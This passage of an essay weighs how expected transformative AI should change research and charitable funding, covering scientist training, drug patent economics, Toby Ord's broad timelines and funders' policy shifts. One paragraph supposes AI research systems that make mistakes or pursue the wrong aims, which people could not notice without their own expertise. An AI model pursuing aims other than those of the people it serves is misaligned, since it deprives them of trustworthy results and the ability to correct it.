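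0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 ≈ 0.67

Both countries should therefore sign. Once one of them has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and sharing is worth 0.89, so it no longer has a selfish reason to agree. Research into how the countries could verify and enforce such an agreement is useful only if it comes early enough for them to sign before either wins.

The main objection is that the research may not affect the decision. Politicians can ignore a good study of space law, and researchers may prepare for the wrong problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that someone in 1925 could hardly have foreseen many of the century's main challenges. This uncertainty favours work that would help with many decisions, such as better forecasting, over detailed plans for one imagined future.

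### Trained people as insurance

Research also trains researchers, and the world will need them if the transition comes late. If universities stopped training scientists for ten years, a profession with 40-year careers would shrink by about a quarter and have no one in the first ten years of a career. Universities would then have to rebuild with fewer teachers.

Nanshu Lu of the University of Texas says her university is already hiring doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers more carefully, partly because of uncertain funding and partly because of AI. Dnevnik.hr's *I znanstvenici osjećaju nelagodu zbog AI-ja*, a Croatian report on *Nature*'s interviews with more than 40 researchers, quotes her and her colleague Claus Wilke. He warns that this might briefly buy more research per dollar, but would destroy the supply of new scientists and lead to a long decline. Undark's *What the Rise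 of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports similar fears among critics of AI scientists.

People may need training even if the transition comes soon. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI is more accurate and efficient than human scientists. They argue that people should still understand scientific results, be able to challenge them, and keep the skills to continue without any particular AI system. Otherwise people couldn't notice when the systems made mistakes or pursued the wrong aims. People would also still have to decide which questions matter to them. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an election, which would be necessary even if an AI system could predict the winner.

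The obvious objection is that lives would be lost if human-led research found a cure later than AI would have. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors could use a treatment that had passed its trials while scientists worked out why it worked, as they did for more than a century with general anaesthesia. They accept that speed may have to come first in an emergency, and that money spent on understanding old results can't pay for new ones.

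This is a good case for keeping some experts in every field, but it doesn't show that universities need as many as they have now. A country can insure against a late transition without training every possible student. A doctorate that mainly teaches routine programming and basic data analysis is also poor insurance, because AI is taking over those skills first.

### What patients gain and what investors earn

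Research can be worth a lot to society and very little to whoever pays for it. Drug development is an example. A patent usually lasts 20 years from the application, so a company that applies in 2026 and gets its drug approved in 2034 has 12 years to sell it without competition from copies. At a profit of $500 million a year, it would earn $6 billion. But if a better drug developed by an AI system takes over the market in 2037, the company would earn only $1.5 billion. If development costs $2.5 billion, including failed drugs, the company shouldn't develop the drug.

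Patients may see it differently. If the drug saves 10,000 lives a year and nothing else would have worked before 2037, it saves 30,000 lives in those three years for about $83,000 each, which most rich countries would consider a bargain.

*The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) discusses a growth model in which each innovation replaces an earlier one. AI makes innovations more frequent, which shortens the useful life of existing ideas. In a simple version of such models, the value of a product to its owner is

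yearly profit / (interest rate + yearly chance of replacement)

With an interest rate of 8% and a 5% chance of replacement each year, the drug is worth 7.7 years of profit to its owner. If the chance rises to 50%, it is worth only 1.7 years. The owner loses when a better drug replaces it, but patients gain. The designers of the new drug may also have learned from the old drug's trials, though the company that paid for those trials doesn't benefit from this.

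Investors may abandon useful research because a later product could overtake it, but they may also fund research that makes a product available only slightly sooner. If two companies are about to finish nearly the same drug, the one that applies for the patent a month earlier may earn billions, while patients get the drug only a month sooner. Governments could keep investors from abandoning useful research by offering a prize for an approved drug or promising to buy it.

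More capable researchers could also easily overtake today's search for drug candidates, but a trial needs patients and years of observation, whoever designs it. Even so, a trial started now can lose its value to a later one. If a company starts a seven-year trial of a weak drug in 2026 and an AI system designs a much stronger drug in 2028, the stronger drug might finish its trials in 2032, a year before the weak one, because it takes fewer patients to show that it works.

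### Does AI make other charitable work useless?

Donors face the same question about work on malaria, farm animals or nuclear weapons. Some people argue that if very capable AI arrives soon and does what people want, it will solve these problems, and that if it doesn't do what people want, everyone may die anyway. Others think the world will change so unpredictably that donors should save their money until they can see what it needs.

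Defenders of other causes reply that several years of benefits are valuable in themselves. A mosquito net lasts about three years, so a transition in ten years wouldn't change the benefit of a net handed out today. New inventions also don't solve political problems. Good HIV drugs exist, but patients lose access to them when governments cut funding. Both sides of a dispute could also use AI. For example, one side could use it to develop meat without animals, and the other to make factory farms more profitable.

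These replies refute the claim that work outside AI is useless, but not the weaker claim that it loses perhaps half or nine-tenths of its value. A malaria project that loses 70% of its value might still be the best use of a donor's money if it used to be far better than the alternatives. If it was only slightly better, the donor should switch. Some work outside AI becomes more important. For example, making the ingredients of biological weapons harder to buy matters more if AI makes it easier to learn how to make the weapons.

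People who want to move money towards AI can argue that present research is useless, but their stronger argument is that preparing for AI might do much more good. Donors have to compare particular projects to answer that argument, because whether AI will eventually solve malaria doesn't settle it.

### Spreading research across dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that if nobody knows when transformative AI will come, a community of researchers shouldn't base all its plans on one date. He roughly defines transformative AI as AI that could double the rate of technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred years from now. He sees about a one in five chance that it will come within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

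That figure fits a book meant to prepare people for the transition, because the book only has to arrive in time. The figure is too high for research whose benefits build up over many years, such as the five-year project in the previous section, which kept only 46% of its value.

Ord lists several kinds of work that can be very valuable if there is time, including founding a new field of research, training students and completing a doctorate. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for AI. But he thinks the world should prepare more for an early transition, because we would be least ready for it.

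In a simple model that combines these points, there is a 30% chance of an early transition and a 70% chance of a late one, and each kind of research helps in only one case. If the benefit grows with the square root of spending, a funder with $100 million should spend about $16 million on research for the early case and $84 million on research for the late one. If the early research would do three times as much good because so few people are prepared, that $16 million rises to $62 million. Under either assumption, the funder should support some of each, since the first projects in a neglected area do the most good.

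An individual researcher can't easily divide a career in this way and may do better to specialise, but the whole community shouldn't make the same choice. Ord worries that people who already work on the risks of AI may be neglecting projects that take five years or more.

### What funders have changed

No government or large research funder appears to have cancelled a type of research because AI will soon do it better. The biggest policy change has been to spend more on AI as a research tool.

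The main example is *Science* (2026), a report to President Trump by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Eos, it recommends directing money towards AI, working more closely with private companies and rebuilding the federal system for funding science. The University of Washington's *OSTP Releases "Science"* (2026) says research agencies had 90 days to submit plans to carry it out and must follow its guidance in their 2028 budget requests.

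Daily Maverick's *Burning down the ivory tower* (2026) describes the report's argument as a case for funding research infrastructure, such as automated laboratories, databases and computing power, instead of individual projects. The Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme that began in November 2025, has more than $5 billion in commitments and aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Shared data and equipment are among the most likely to keep their value, so this policy fits the case for preparing for a transition. But doubling in ten years means growth of only about 7% a year, and the government isn't telling scientists to wait.

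Charitable funders have discussed timing more openly. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder, says it now spends its money for global health and wellbeing faster, partly because transformative AI could soon make the world much richer and reduce the need for global health donations. For example, if there is a 50% chance that a donation in ten years will no longer be needed, saving the money makes sense only if it at least doubles by then, which takes a return of about 7% a year. Coefficient Giving also has other reasons, including that Good Ventures, a foundation that supplies much of its money, has long preferred to spend faster.

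Coefficient Giving hasn't yet worked out what to do about the rest of its health and science funding. In a call for proposals, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, it says the vast majority of this work isn't focused on transformative AI and offers to pay for research on how grants should change. Mousa, a programme officer there, notes that global health charities have traditionally assumed the future will be fairly similar to the past.

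*Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* argues that funders outside AI should at least make more grants that would still be useful if AI advanced quickly. It compares the situation to the 2024 US election, when many health and climate funders knew Donald Trump had about a 50% chance of winning but were unprepared for the cuts to foreign aid and climate spending that followed.
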